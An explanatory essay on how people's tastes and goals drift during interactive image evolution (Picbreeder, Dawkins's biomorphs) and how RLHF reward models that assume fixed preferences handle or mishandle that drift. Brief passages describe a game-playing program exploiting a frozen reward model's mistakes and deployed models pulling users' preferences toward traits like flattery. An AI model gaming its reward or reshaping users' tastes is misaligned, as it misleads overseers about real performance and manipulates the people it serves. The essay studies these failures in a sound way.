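# How human taste changes during interactive selection, and what this means for reward models that assume fixed preferences

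## How interactive evolution and reward modelling use human judgement

Interactive evolution searches for designs using a person's choices instead of a written measure of quality. In reward modelling, a model learns from people's choices to score any output, and an AI system then learns to produce outputs that score well. Both methods rely on the fact that people can often recognise a picture or an answer they like without being able to say what makes it good. However, the two methods treat those choices very differently, which matters when people change their minds partway through.

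### Breeding images by eye

Suppose a person sees 15 small abstract images on a screen. She clicks the two she likes best and presses "Evolve". The program mixes the settings behind those two images, makes some small random changes, and fills the screen with new images that resemble them. One has a curve a bit like a wing, so she picks only that one. In the third round, most of the images have the curve, and one has a mirrored pair of curves. She picks that one, and by now she is hoping to get an image of an insect.

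*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website of the same name, where users evolve pictures in more or less this way. The user can select from one to 14 of the 15 images, go back to an earlier round, ask for a fresh set from the same parents, or change how large the random alterations are. A small network of mathematical functions produces each image by turning the position of a point into a colour. The program alters the network, so the user only has to judge the picture.

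Each round of showing, choosing and varying candidates is a generation, and whoever chooses is the selector. Her taste is the rule by which she ranks candidates, including how much she values novelty. She may also have a goal, which is what she is trying to get at a given moment, and it can change while her taste stays the same.

The method goes back to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described his program in *Accumulating small change*, a chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program drew branching line figures, which he called biomorphs, from nine numbers that served as genes. Each child differed from its parent by one step in one gene. According to *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, the screen showed a parent and fourteen offspring, so Dawkins too was choosing among 15. He had expected trees and hoped for willows and cedars. When a figure began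 to look like an insect, he started breeding from whichever child looked most like one. In his experience, the human selector was usually "capricious and opportunistic".

Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, replaced the nine numbers with formulas that could grow longer as they evolved, which allowed a much wider range of images. The user saw 20 to 40 candidates and chose one or two as parents. Sims noticed that people could either pick whatever came closest to a goal they had in mind or follow whatever looked interesting, without a goal. He also pointed out that when success depends on human opinion, there is no single best image for the search to find.

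*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, describes engineers using the same loop to fit hearing aids and light computer-generated scenes. Takagi's main concern was that people tire after 10 or 20 generations, which is often too few to reach a good result. Picbreeder eases this problem through branching, which lets users continue evolving images that others have published.

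Writers on these systems don't quite agree in how they describe the user's selections. Bullock (2006) wrote that the biomorphs evolve to reflect the taste of the user. Taste could stay fixed in this description while the drawings evolve towards it. Ray (1996), in *Aesthetic Selection*, wrote that the selection criteria in Sims's system are whimsical and change in each generation as new choices appear. Both are passing remarks, and deciding between them would take measurement.

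### Training a system on stored comparisons

In reward modelling a second model stands between the person and the system. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted simulated robots and game-playing programs to learn behaviour for which nobody had written a score, such as a backflip. Their set-up ran three processes side by side:

1. The program acted in its simulated world and adjusted itself by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The reward came from the reward model's predictions.
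2. A person watched pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. She marked which was better, or marked them as equally good, or said that she could not compare them.
3. Her judgements went into a database (minus the pairs she could not compare), and the researchers' software fitted the reward model to everything collected so far. It did this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two options' scores into the chance that a person prefers one of them.

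The updated reward model then supplied the rewards for the first process, and the cycle repeated. This method saved human time. A program of this kind may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions and used the reward model to score the rest. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

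Developers of language models adopted the same method as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual three steps: people compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with higher predicted reward. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from a reference version.

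In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, Lambert describes companies that pay workers to compare responses under long written instructions and deliver the results in weekly batches. A typical contract might run for six weeks. Workers may be able to rate how strongly they prefer one response, but developers have commonly discarded that rating and trained only on which response won. Lambert also warns that the winner is often just the better of the two responses shown, and that both may be wrong.

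Learning from the choices people make while breeding images is an old idea. Dawkins suggested in 1986 that a computer could remember the qualities people had favoured and go on selecting for them. Sims proposed saving the choices from many sessions and building a system that could learn from them what makes an image succeed. Takagi called a system analytical if it models the person's judgement and then works from the model, and synthetic if it keeps the person in the loop as a black box. He preferred the synthetic approach for matters of taste because personal preferences are hard to model perfectly. Christiano and colleagues cite an early Picbreeder paper as related work.

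### What becomes of a choice

In the image session, the program uses each choice once, to produce the next generation. If the woman who was breeding insects decides she would rather have a face, she clicks the image that looks most like one, and the next images descend from it. The program keeps no estimate of her earlier preference for insects that could offset her new choice.

The user's earlier choices still limit what she can get. The images on the screen descend from insects, and a face may be many generations away. Dawkins had a similar problem with his own insects, which he lost when he switched off the computer because the first version of his program could not save genes. He had great trouble breeding them again, even though he knew the genes he had started from and had pictures of the whole sequence.

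In reward modelling, the choice stays in the database and continues to affect the model. Suppose the woman judges 1,000 pairs, each an insect and a face, and always chooses the insect, but then changes her mind and chooses the face in the next ten. A reward model that fits all 1,010 answers equally will put the chance that she prefers an insect at about 99%, and a system trained on it will keep producing insects. If the developers had stopped collecting comparisons before she changed her mind, the estimate would stay at 100%. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes two ways a learned reward can fail. It can go stale, as in this example, or the system can find a way to exploit it.

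The severity of this problem depends on whether people keep providing new judgements. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which gathers more during training. Christiano and colleagues tested the offline version, and it performed badly. In the video game Pong, their program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

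The judge in that test was a computer program with fixed preferences, so the result cannot be evidence about changing preferences. The problem arose because the learning program had reached situations that the early clips did not cover. A reward model can therefore go out of date even when the judge's preferences stay the same. Fresh comparisons fix that problem, but when the judge's preferences do change, they correct the model only slowly if the old comparisons keep their full weight.

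*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) quantifies the errors that result from ignoring later feedback. In its proof, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is right at first, and at a random moment the other becomes right. A system that gets no feedback cannot tell when this change happens. Even if it follows the best strategy, which is to switch actions halfway through, it will be wrong about a quarter of the time on average, however long the run. A system that corrects itself after its first mistake makes about one mistake per change. The proof assumes that a single mistake reveals the right action, which is generous, since one click on one image out of 15 reveals much less.

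Some products now use the same interface for interactive evolution and reward modelling. Midjourney and most other popular image generators offer several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that the companies use people's choices to train their models further. A user may be looking for a picture she can use, or following an idea that has just occurred to her, but the company also treats her choice as data about what people like.

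### The assumption of stationary preference

Combining a person's choices from different times makes sense only if they are all evidence about the same thing. Stationary preference is the assumption that all her choices reflect one unchanging ranking r, where r(x) is how highly she ranks an output x. Anyone who fits a reward model on this assumption has to attribute conflicts between her choices to error.

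Developers rarely state the assumption, because it is built into the procedure. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) says that training a single reward model on everyone's comparisons assumes that preferences are stable over time and alike from person to person. Sun, Xu and Wei doubt both, and write that even one person's judgements may shift as she gains experience, meets new contexts or adapts her goals. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) identifies a further assumption, that people can judge an output properly before they have tried to use it.

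The assumption that preferences stay fixed is much safer for short tasks with a set goal than for long, open-ended use. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and spent at most about five hours comparing clips, so they had little time or reason to drop the goal they were given. A person who plays with an image generator for months has no assigned goal and has more time for their taste to change.

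### Four ways to seem to change one's mind

In round 3 of the image session, the woman prefers a winged shape to a round shape. When she sees the same two shapes in round 12, she picks the round shape. At least four things could explain the change.

- Her goal has changed. She wanted an insect and now wants a face, though she likes insects and faces as much as she ever did.
- Her taste has changed. After ten rounds of spiky shapes she finds them tiresome, and she would now rank the round one higher whatever she was trying to make.
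- She knows more about what is possible. She would have liked a face all along but had no idea that the program could make one until she saw two dots that looked like eyes.
- She is tired or careless, and clicked without really looking.

The first two are drift, a change over time in the selector's taste or goal, whatever its cause. The third can easily lead to the first, since people seldom aim for things they think impossible. Dawkins, for example, learned that the program could produce insects and then wanted them, so he gained knowledge and a new goal within a few generations. We can't tell from his story whether his taste changed too, because he may always have preferred an insect to a willow.

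Someone training a reward model needs to respond to the four differently. Error is easy to handle because more data averages it out. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Averaging doesn't work for a new goal or a new taste, because it blends what the person wants now with what they used to want.

New knowledge can change a selector's choices even if her ranking of finished pictures stays the same. When she picks a parent for the next generation, she is partly judging what its offspring might look like. She may find a round shape ugly but choose it because it could evolve into a face. A reward model that treated this choice as a preference for the picture itself would wrongly learn that she likes round shapes.

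In 2001, Takagi described the selector as rating each candidate by its distance from a target in her mind, and he accepted that both the target and her sense of distance would fluctuate. Simulations based on measured human fluctuations suggested that evolutionary search copes well with these small changes, but they provide little evidence about a target that moves permanently. Takagi also observed that people rate candidates relative to the others in the same generation, so the same image may get different scores in different generations. He wrote that these differences become noise for a program that tries to learn a person's judgement from her old ratings.

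Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people reverse their choices. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

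On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs. Some seemed to simplify their decisions over time by weighing fewer facts about the patients, while others varied in a way that looked random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but that the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone. The pairs in their study did not depend on participants' earlier answers, so the 6 to 20% does not include any change caused by a system adapting to them.

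## Reward modelling: estimating a fixed preference or tracking a moving one

Developers who assume fixed preferences treat inconsistent answers, like those in the kidney study, as noisy measurements of the same value. They estimate one score for each output and expect the errors to average out.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, make the general case for learning a score this way. They assume that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from her feedback, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise a good one, so she can train a robot to do one without demonstrating it herself.

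Leike and colleagues also see an advantage in learning the score separately from the behaviour. When a system misbehaves, its developers can check whether the reward model scored the bad behaviour highly or training failed to follow a good reward model. They can also keep the reward model and attach a more capable learning program to it. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences a system should serve, and considered one system with one user.

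### The formula and the fit

The Bradley-Terry model starts by giving each option a positive strength, p. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). As Lambert explains, people usually write the strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

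A's chance of being preferred depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

To fit the model, a program looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If w is the winner of a comparison and l is the loser, it minimises this loss:

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l))

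Each comparison adds a penalty to the sum, which depends on the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. A choice assigned an 88% chance adds 0.13, and one assigned 12% adds 2.13, so the penalty is largest when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice.

Stationarity enters through the score r, which depends on the output (and, for a language model, on the prompt) but not on who is choosing or when. Every comparison also has the same weight. Shuffling the dates in the database would therefore change neither the loss nor the fitted scores.

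Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, adopted this assumption openly. It had ranked chatbots by Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more influence. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a switch to Bradley-Terry, when the site had over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. The new ratings were much more stable, but they required assuming that a chatbot's performance never changes. The site, now called Arena, explains that under this assumption "game order does not matter". Companies sometimes alter their chatbots, so LMSYS ranked dated versions of GPT-4 separately. Voters may change too, but they have no version numbers that would let the site separate them in the same way.

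### What one fixed score makes possible

If every comparison is evidence about the same score, the evidence accumulates, and a fairly small number of judgements can guide a lot of training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a Google DeepMind method that updates the reward model and the language model as choices arrive, and selects comparisons likely to be informative. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. They extrapolate that with a million comparisons it would match offline training on a billion.

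Savings like these require preferences to be somewhat stable. If preferences changed completely from day to day, one day's comparisons would be useless the next, and nobody could learn a reward from them. Even people who think preferences drift have to assume that they stay stable for a while.

The assumption also makes the best fit unique. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley-Terry loss has exactly one best set of scores once it includes a small penalty for large scores. Without the penalty, a pair on which everyone agreed would push the gap between its two scores towards infinity. The proof assumes that each option can have its own score, and it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find the best fit.

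Developers often don't need a reward model's scores to be right. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the model only has to put outputs in the right order. A model that assumes fixed preferences can therefore still work after some drift. If support for A falls from 80% to 60%, an estimate of 70% misstates the current strength of the preference but still ranks A first. Drift does the most damage when it reverses the order.

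Finally, developers can test the fit by holding back some comparisons and counting how many the model predicts correctly. The held-back comparisons need to be newer than the ones used for fitting, because a random sample of old and new comparisons can hide a recent change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. For the least consistent participants, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training, and the rise was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. The rise was smaller for everyone else. This simple test therefore showed that the assumption of fixed preferences failed much more for some people than for others.

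Lambert is more sceptical about the foundations. The mathematical justification for representing preferences by a single number comes from a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires preferences to meet several conditions, such as forming a consistent order. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and combine many qualities that a reward model has to reduce to one number. A defender can reply that a reward model only has to be accurate enough for its job while the job lasts, even if it isn't a true account of a person's mind.

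### How defenders deal with drift

One answer is to keep the job short, as Christiano and colleagues did with their contractors. Commercial projects last longer, and the developer's own goals may change along the way. In the typical $500,000 or so contract that Lambert describes, the goals and methods are still narrowing when the first batches of data arrive, and much of that early data is discarded.

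The second answer is fresh data. Leike and colleagues describe what can happen without it. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new game-playing program against it. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed, because the program had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A person still giving feedback could have spotted and corrected the problem.

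Fresh feedback can also help a system track a change in preferences. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that writes personalised summaries of product reviews and learns from feedback after each one. In one test, a simulated reader's interest moved gradually from one aspect of the product to another. Both versions of the system followed the change with a lag, but the one that picked its material partly at random recovered better, probably because it was less likely to get stuck on the old topic.

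The third answer is to add context to the reward model's input. Someone who wants short answers at work and long ones at home may have one stable preference that covers both settings. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that many apparent changes in taste are stable tastes responding to changed circumstances. A developer can apply this idea by replacing r(x) with r(x, c), where c describes the circumstances. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the date of a comparison or the identity of the person making it.

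Sun and colleagues want a model to infer a person's current reward function from a few of her choices, given in the input, so that it doesn't need retraining whenever her preferences change. They found that choices alone were not enough to recover the right reward, but that adding the time each choice took made this possible in theory. A quicker choice suggests a stronger preference between the two options. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a standard psychological model of this relationship, in which evidence about the options builds up until it reaches a threshold.

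Adding context to defend the assumption of fixed preferences can make the assumption impossible to refute, because any change of mind can count as a fixed preference if c includes enough about the person's life. Adding context only helps a developer who can work out which circumstances matter and record them.

### Two hundred votes and a change of mind

Suppose users of an image generator compare an insect, A, with a face, B. Of the first 100 votes, 80 favour the insect. Tastes then change, and only 30 of the next 100 do. With two options, the only thing to fit is the gap between their scores, d = r(A) − r(B). The insect has 110 votes and the face has 90, so the loss is:

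L(d) = −110 log σ(d) − 90 log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when σ(d) matches the insect's share of the votes, which is 110/200, or 55%. The gap d is then log(0.55/0.45), or +0.20. The late votes alone give log(0.30/0.70), or −0.85. The pooled model therefore ranks the insect first, although current users prefer the face by more than two to one.

A developer could give each early vote less weight. At a weight of 0.2, the 100 early votes count as 20, of which 16 favour the insect. Adding the late votes gives the insect 46 out of 120.

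| Weight of each early vote | Estimated support for the insect | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | +0.20 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 38% | −0.48 |
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 |

Giving the early votes a weight of zero produces the best estimate here, but only because we know that tastes changed and when. If tastes hadn't changed, discarding those votes would waste half the data. A weight of 0.2 is a compromise that gives about as much precision as 138 equally weighted votes. Lowering the weight of the early votes reduces how much they distort the estimate after a change, but makes the estimate noisier.

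Collecting more votes would also eventually correct the ranking. If the early votes kept their full weight and 30% of new voters chose the insect, the face would come out ahead only after more than 150 late votes.

Training can turn a small error in the score into a large error in behaviour. If τ is the strength of the RLHF penalty that keeps a model close to its reference version, the best policy multiplies that version's odds of producing A over B by e^(d/τ), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the reference version is equally likely to draw an insect or a face. With the pooled gap of +0.20, the trained model draws the insect 88% of the time. With the gap of −0.48, it does so less than 1% of the time. *Controllable AI* explains that the penalty limits how far the system can move but can't correct an outdated reward.

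Pooling can have stranger results with more than two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if something hidden affects people's choices, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count. This measure, taken from a voting system, is an option's average chance of beating another. Their proof assumes unlimited data with all pairs equally common, so collecting more of the same comparisons would not change the result.

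Suppose a person first ranks four pictures in the order insect, bird, flower, face, and later ranks them face, bird, flower, insect. A reward model is trained on her comparisons, half from each period. The bird beats the flower every time and each of the others half the time, so its average win rate is 67%. The insect and the face each average 50%, and the flower 33%. The model would rank the bird first, although it was never her favourite.

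Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the method detected that the data mixed two standards. In the example, it could show that the insect and the face are contested, but not which of them she likes now, because it doesn't use the dates.

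### Discounting old comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add dates to the model. They let the score depend on time, so that r(x, t) is how highly people rank x at time t, and aim to estimate the score at the present time, T. Their method is a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model first. DPO measures an output's score by how much more probable it has become than it was under the reference version:

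s(x) = τ log(π(x) / π_ref(x))

Here π(x) is the probability that the model in training gives response x to its prompt, and π_ref(x) is the reference version's probability. Ordinary DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) does the same but multiplies each comparison's penalty by a weight that depends on its date, t:

L = − Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(s(w) − s(l))

The discount parameter, γ, lies between 0 and 1. The most recent comparisons have a weight of 1, and each step into the past multiplies the weight by γ. If γ is 0.95, a comparison's weight halves after about 14 steps and falls to 0.2, the weight in the insect example, after about 31. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

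Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one for present preferences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this limit scales as d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), where d is the number of features that determine the score, n is the number of comparisons, and B is a cap on the total change in preferences over the whole period, whether sudden or gradual.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

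- The score is a weighted sum of known features, and both the weights and the features stay within fixed limits.
- The reference model produces varied enough responses to reveal how each feature matters.
- Every time step supplies comparisons, in numbers that stay between two fixed limits.
- The developer knows B in advance and uses it to set γ.

Knowing B is a demanding requirement, since it means knowing how much people will have changed their minds. Halving the bound also takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods that assume fixed preferences need four times as many. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, B grows with n and the bound gets worse over time. The guarantee is therefore most useful when preferences change by a limited amount over a long record.

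Son and colleagues measured how often each method correctly ranked new pairs of responses according to the preferences at the end of the period. They started with artificial data in which preference weights changed gradually during the middle third of 100 steps. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A method that used only the most recent steps did about as well when its window contained only comparisons made after the change, but it learned more slowly and was more sensitive to window size.

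They then trained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three datasets that each covered 100 time steps.

| Dataset | Source of the drift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on global issues | Labels shift gradually from US opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60%, methods without discounting around 55% |
| General chatbot responses | Labels switch from one reward model's judgements to another's at step 51, 66 or 81 | NS-DPO stays above 50%, with leads of up to about 20 points after late, strong changes |
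| Responses to potentially harmful requests | Labels shift gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead of ordinary DPO |

The advantage was largest when the change came late and reversed most of the labels, which is when outdated comparisons do the most harm. NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same, so discounting barely reduced performance in that case. Son and colleagues also tried the extra-context approach by adding the time step to each prompt, but it made no meaningful difference.

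These results show that discounting works when the drift has the shape the method was designed for. Son and colleagues constructed the drift by blending the opinions of two countries or switching between automated judges, so nobody in the experiments actually changed their mind. For the safety dataset, they calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. In every test, preferences moved once, in one direction, and the final evaluation used the new preferences. If preferences had swung back, the old comparisons would have become useful again just as the method was reducing their weight.

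Discounting feedback by age also treats all of a person's preferences as equally outdated. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) object in *PEARL* that a user who comes to prefer detailed answers to short ones still wants accuracy. A method that discounts all her old feedback has to relearn that she cares about it.

PEARL picks one response from several and learns from the user's rating. Like similar programs, it keeps track of how much evidence it has about each kind of response and occasionally tries less familiar ones. In the standard approach, a program's confidence can only grow. PEARL lowers its confidence when a prediction is wrong by more than the recent average for that user, but only for the combination of features involved in the mistake. It then experiments more with responses of that kind and leaves the rest of what it has learned unchanged.

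Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models, and simulated changes in some of those people's preferences. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than always choosing the response with the best predicted rating. It beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. Models that had stopped learning did worse than choosing at random. The results support selective forgetting where drift is partial, but the drift was again simulated, so we can't learn from them how often real changes of mind are partial.

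### Decision makers who change their minds during a search

Researchers in interactive evolution had worked on the same problem earlier. Hao, Liu and Kong (2012), in *Gradual Drifting of the User's Preference in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, noted that when a user's preference drifts, her ratings of earlier candidates stop being valid. They looked for ways to use those ratings to speed up the search without misdirecting it.

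Much of the later work concerns problems with conflicting objectives, such as designing a water system that is cheap to build and also limits flood damage. A program evolves a set of designs and occasionally prompts a decision maker to rank a few of them. It learns from her rankings which trade-offs she prefers and concentrates the search on designs that make them. Her priorities often change during the search as she sees what is achievable.

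*Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways to handle changing preferences. A program called BC-EMOA gives less weight to old answers when it learns the decision maker's preferences, much as NS-DPO does. It also keeps its candidate designs varied. Other researchers archive earlier designs and, when preferences change, bring back those closest to what the decision maker now wants.

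Variety and archives can supply good candidates, whereas discounting only changes which of the existing candidates win. If every image descends from insects, a program may have no face to show, however quickly it learns that the user now wants one. A similar problem arises with language models, which is why Son and colleagues had to assume that the reference model's responses are varied enough.

Shavarani and colleagues compared three ways for a program to handle a decision maker's rankings. It could keep them all, keep only the latest, or discard the old ones when it detected a change in priorities. It inferred a change when the latest rankings depended on an objective it wasn't currently optimizing. The decision maker was also a program, which ranked five designs in each of nine rounds. In the third round its priorities changed, by amounts ranging from nothing to a complete swap between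 the objectives that mattered and those that didn't.

Keeping only the latest answers gave the worst results at every level of change. A ranking of five designs contains too little information to justify discarding the earlier rankings each time, which is the same trade-off as in the table of votes. Discarding old answers only after detecting a change led to the best final designs and held up well even when the change was severe. Shavarani and colleagues think this method would do better if it kept the old answers that agree with the new ones, which is close to what PEARL does. But their decision maker was also simulated, and its priorities changed on schedule whatever designs it saw, whereas a real person's priorities may change because of the designs.

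### When the system causes the drift

These methods detect or allow for changes in people's choices, but they don't use information about the cause. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes changes caused by a deployed model from changes caused by outside factors, and argues that realistic settings usually involve both.

The shift in the 200 votes may have happened because a popular film made people tired of insects, or because the image generator showed them so many faces over a month that they came to like them. The votes and dates would be the same in both cases, so NS-DPO's loss would be too. In the second case, the faces would score higher because they had changed people's taste.

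Discounting makes this happen sooner. With all votes weighted equally, the face needs more than 150 late votes to overtake the insect. If the early votes have a weight of 0.2, it needs just over 30. Discounting speeds up the response equally whether the change of mind is genuine or caused by the system. Whether a system would have an incentive to cause such changes is a separate question, but a developer who repeatedly deploys a model, collects votes, discounts the old ones and retrains has made it easier for the system to benefit from them.

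*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes how such a loop might work in language models. Users' preferences may drift towards traits that a model already has, such as warmth or flattery. If the developer then updates the model on new preference data, the next version may have more of the same trait. This mechanism is plausible, but users might still turn against a trait once it became extreme.

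*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop of this kind mathematically. In each round, users choose among a model's outputs, and the developer trains the next model on their choices. The users' preferences then move part of the way towards the new model's average output. Choices from earlier rounds have no weight, which is the extreme case of discounting.

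Wei and colleagues prove that if an output has a large enough head start in both the model and the users' preferences, the model eventually produces nothing else and the users' preferences settle on it. They call this "winner lock-in". Many different outputs could win, depending on where the model and the users start. If the developer mixes enough fixed reference data into every round, the model and the users instead reach the same final state from any starting point, and the model can still produce more than one output.

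Wei and colleagues represent users with an equation and assume that the model's outputs always attract them, though real people may get bored. Their result still complicates the case for discounting old data. Discounting makes sense when people have changed their minds for reasons of their own, but if the system changed their minds, data that doesn't move with the system can act as an anchor. A developer who sees only votes and dates can't tell which kind of change has occurred. Keswani and colleagues consider reweighting suitable for legitimate changes of preference, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

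## Picbreeder and the case for letting goals change

The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, who created the website Picbreeder with his students, sees changing one's mind as the way people make their best discoveries. Developers who discount old votes, by contrast, still treat a change of mind as spoiling their data. In his slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley writes, "To achieve our highest goals we must be willing to abandon them." He and his colleague Joel Lehman made the case at book length in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015).

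They observe that an impressive result usually depends on earlier ones that look nothing like it, which they call stepping stones. Someone can't tell which stepping stones lead to a result before she reaches it, so if she keeps only what resembles her goal, she will probably throw away the ones she needs. By keeping whatever interests her for its own sake, she collects starting points, some of which will lead to things she never thought of wanting. To benefit from this, she has to drop her old goal when something better appears. Stanley adds that it is in her interest for other people to follow paths she thinks are wrong, because they may find the stepping stones to her next discovery.

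### How Picbreeder worked

Picbreeder drew its images with small networks called compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. For each point in an image, a network took in the horizontal position, the vertical position and the distance from the centre. It passed these through connected simple functions, such as sine waves and bell curves, and put out a hue, a saturation and a brightness. A bell curve is the same on both sides of its peak, so it produces symmetry, while a sine wave produces repetition. One change to a network could therefore widen both eyes of a face at once.

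The networks started with only a few parts. The NEAT algorithm (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) randomly changed the strengths of their connections and sometimes added a new function or connection, so the images could become more detailed over the generations. By 2010, the average published image came from a network of about 50 functions and 147 connections.

These networks make structured patterns easy to find, but not recognisable ones. Faces and butterflies emerged only when people chose which images to breed. When Secretan and colleagues chose parents at random for about as many generations as users typically took, the resulting images had some geometry but looked like nothing familiar.

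Picbreeder users could publish images they liked, and others could rate them or branch from them. Branching copied the image's network into a new session and left the original in place, so two people with incompatible ideas could take the same image in different directions. An earlier website, the Living Image Project, pooled its users' choices instead. It waited for 300 votes before producing each new generation, and produced 25 generations in 14 months. Secretan and colleagues think it struggled to reach recognisable images because users had no way to coordinate conflicting votes.

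A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons also pools conflicting choices, whereas on Picbreeder nobody had to decide whose preferences to follow. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) argues that this variety of preferences is itself useful. Different users select different images, so the site preserves stepping stones to later images even though no one knows what those will be.

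### The alien and the car

Stanley's favourite example comes from his own use of Picbreeder. According to his slides, he branched from an alien face that another user had bred, because he wanted more alien faces. As he bred them, the eyes moved down the image until they looked like wheels, giving him the beginnings of a car he had not been looking for. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, adds that he quickly bred a recognisable car from there. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) dates the episode to 2007.

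Stanley concludes that the only way to find the car was not to look for it. If he had wanted a car, he would never have picked the alien, which doesn't look like one. He also depended on someone with different interests, because he would not have bred the alien himself. But one success can't show that no other route existed. A user who wanted a car might have got there from another image with two circles near the bottom. The story does show that a person can start with one goal, see something unexpected, and end up pleased with a result that the first goal would have ruled out.

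The site's archive gives a different view of how people reached a car. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), a study that put AI models in the place of Picbreeder's users, traces the published ancestors of a car that people had bred. The paper describes the sequence as a face, an eye, a frog and then a car, but doesn't specify whether this is Stanley's car. If it is, the "frog" may be the image he saw as an alien, since people can label the same image differently.

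The archive also omits what happened during each session. It shows only the image each user published at the end, but the eyes in Stanley's image turned into wheels partway through a session. The published images show that the lineage moved a long way between subjects, but not what anyone wanted at the time. For that we have Stanley's recollection, which he was using to support a theory by the time he made the slides. It is good evidence that his goal changed, but not that his taste did.

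The episode points to a limit of methods that track changing preferences. If a developer had trained a reward model on Stanley's first few choices and used it to train an image generator, the generator would have produced better and better alien faces. The image that changed his mind had its eyes too low, so it would have scored badly and he would probably never have seen it. Discounting his old choices would have helped only after he had changed his mind.

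### What the archive adds

One anecdote can't establish that many discoveries happen this way, so the figures for the whole site matter. By August 2010, Secretan and colleagues had over 7,500 published images to analyse, and 88.1% of them were branches of earlier ones. The median session lasted 11 generations and the mean was about 20. Across all the sessions in an image's ancestry, the median total was 135 generations and the mean was 151. The typical image therefore took far more than the 10 to 20 generations that Takagi considered the limit for one person, although hardly anyone had to work for that long.

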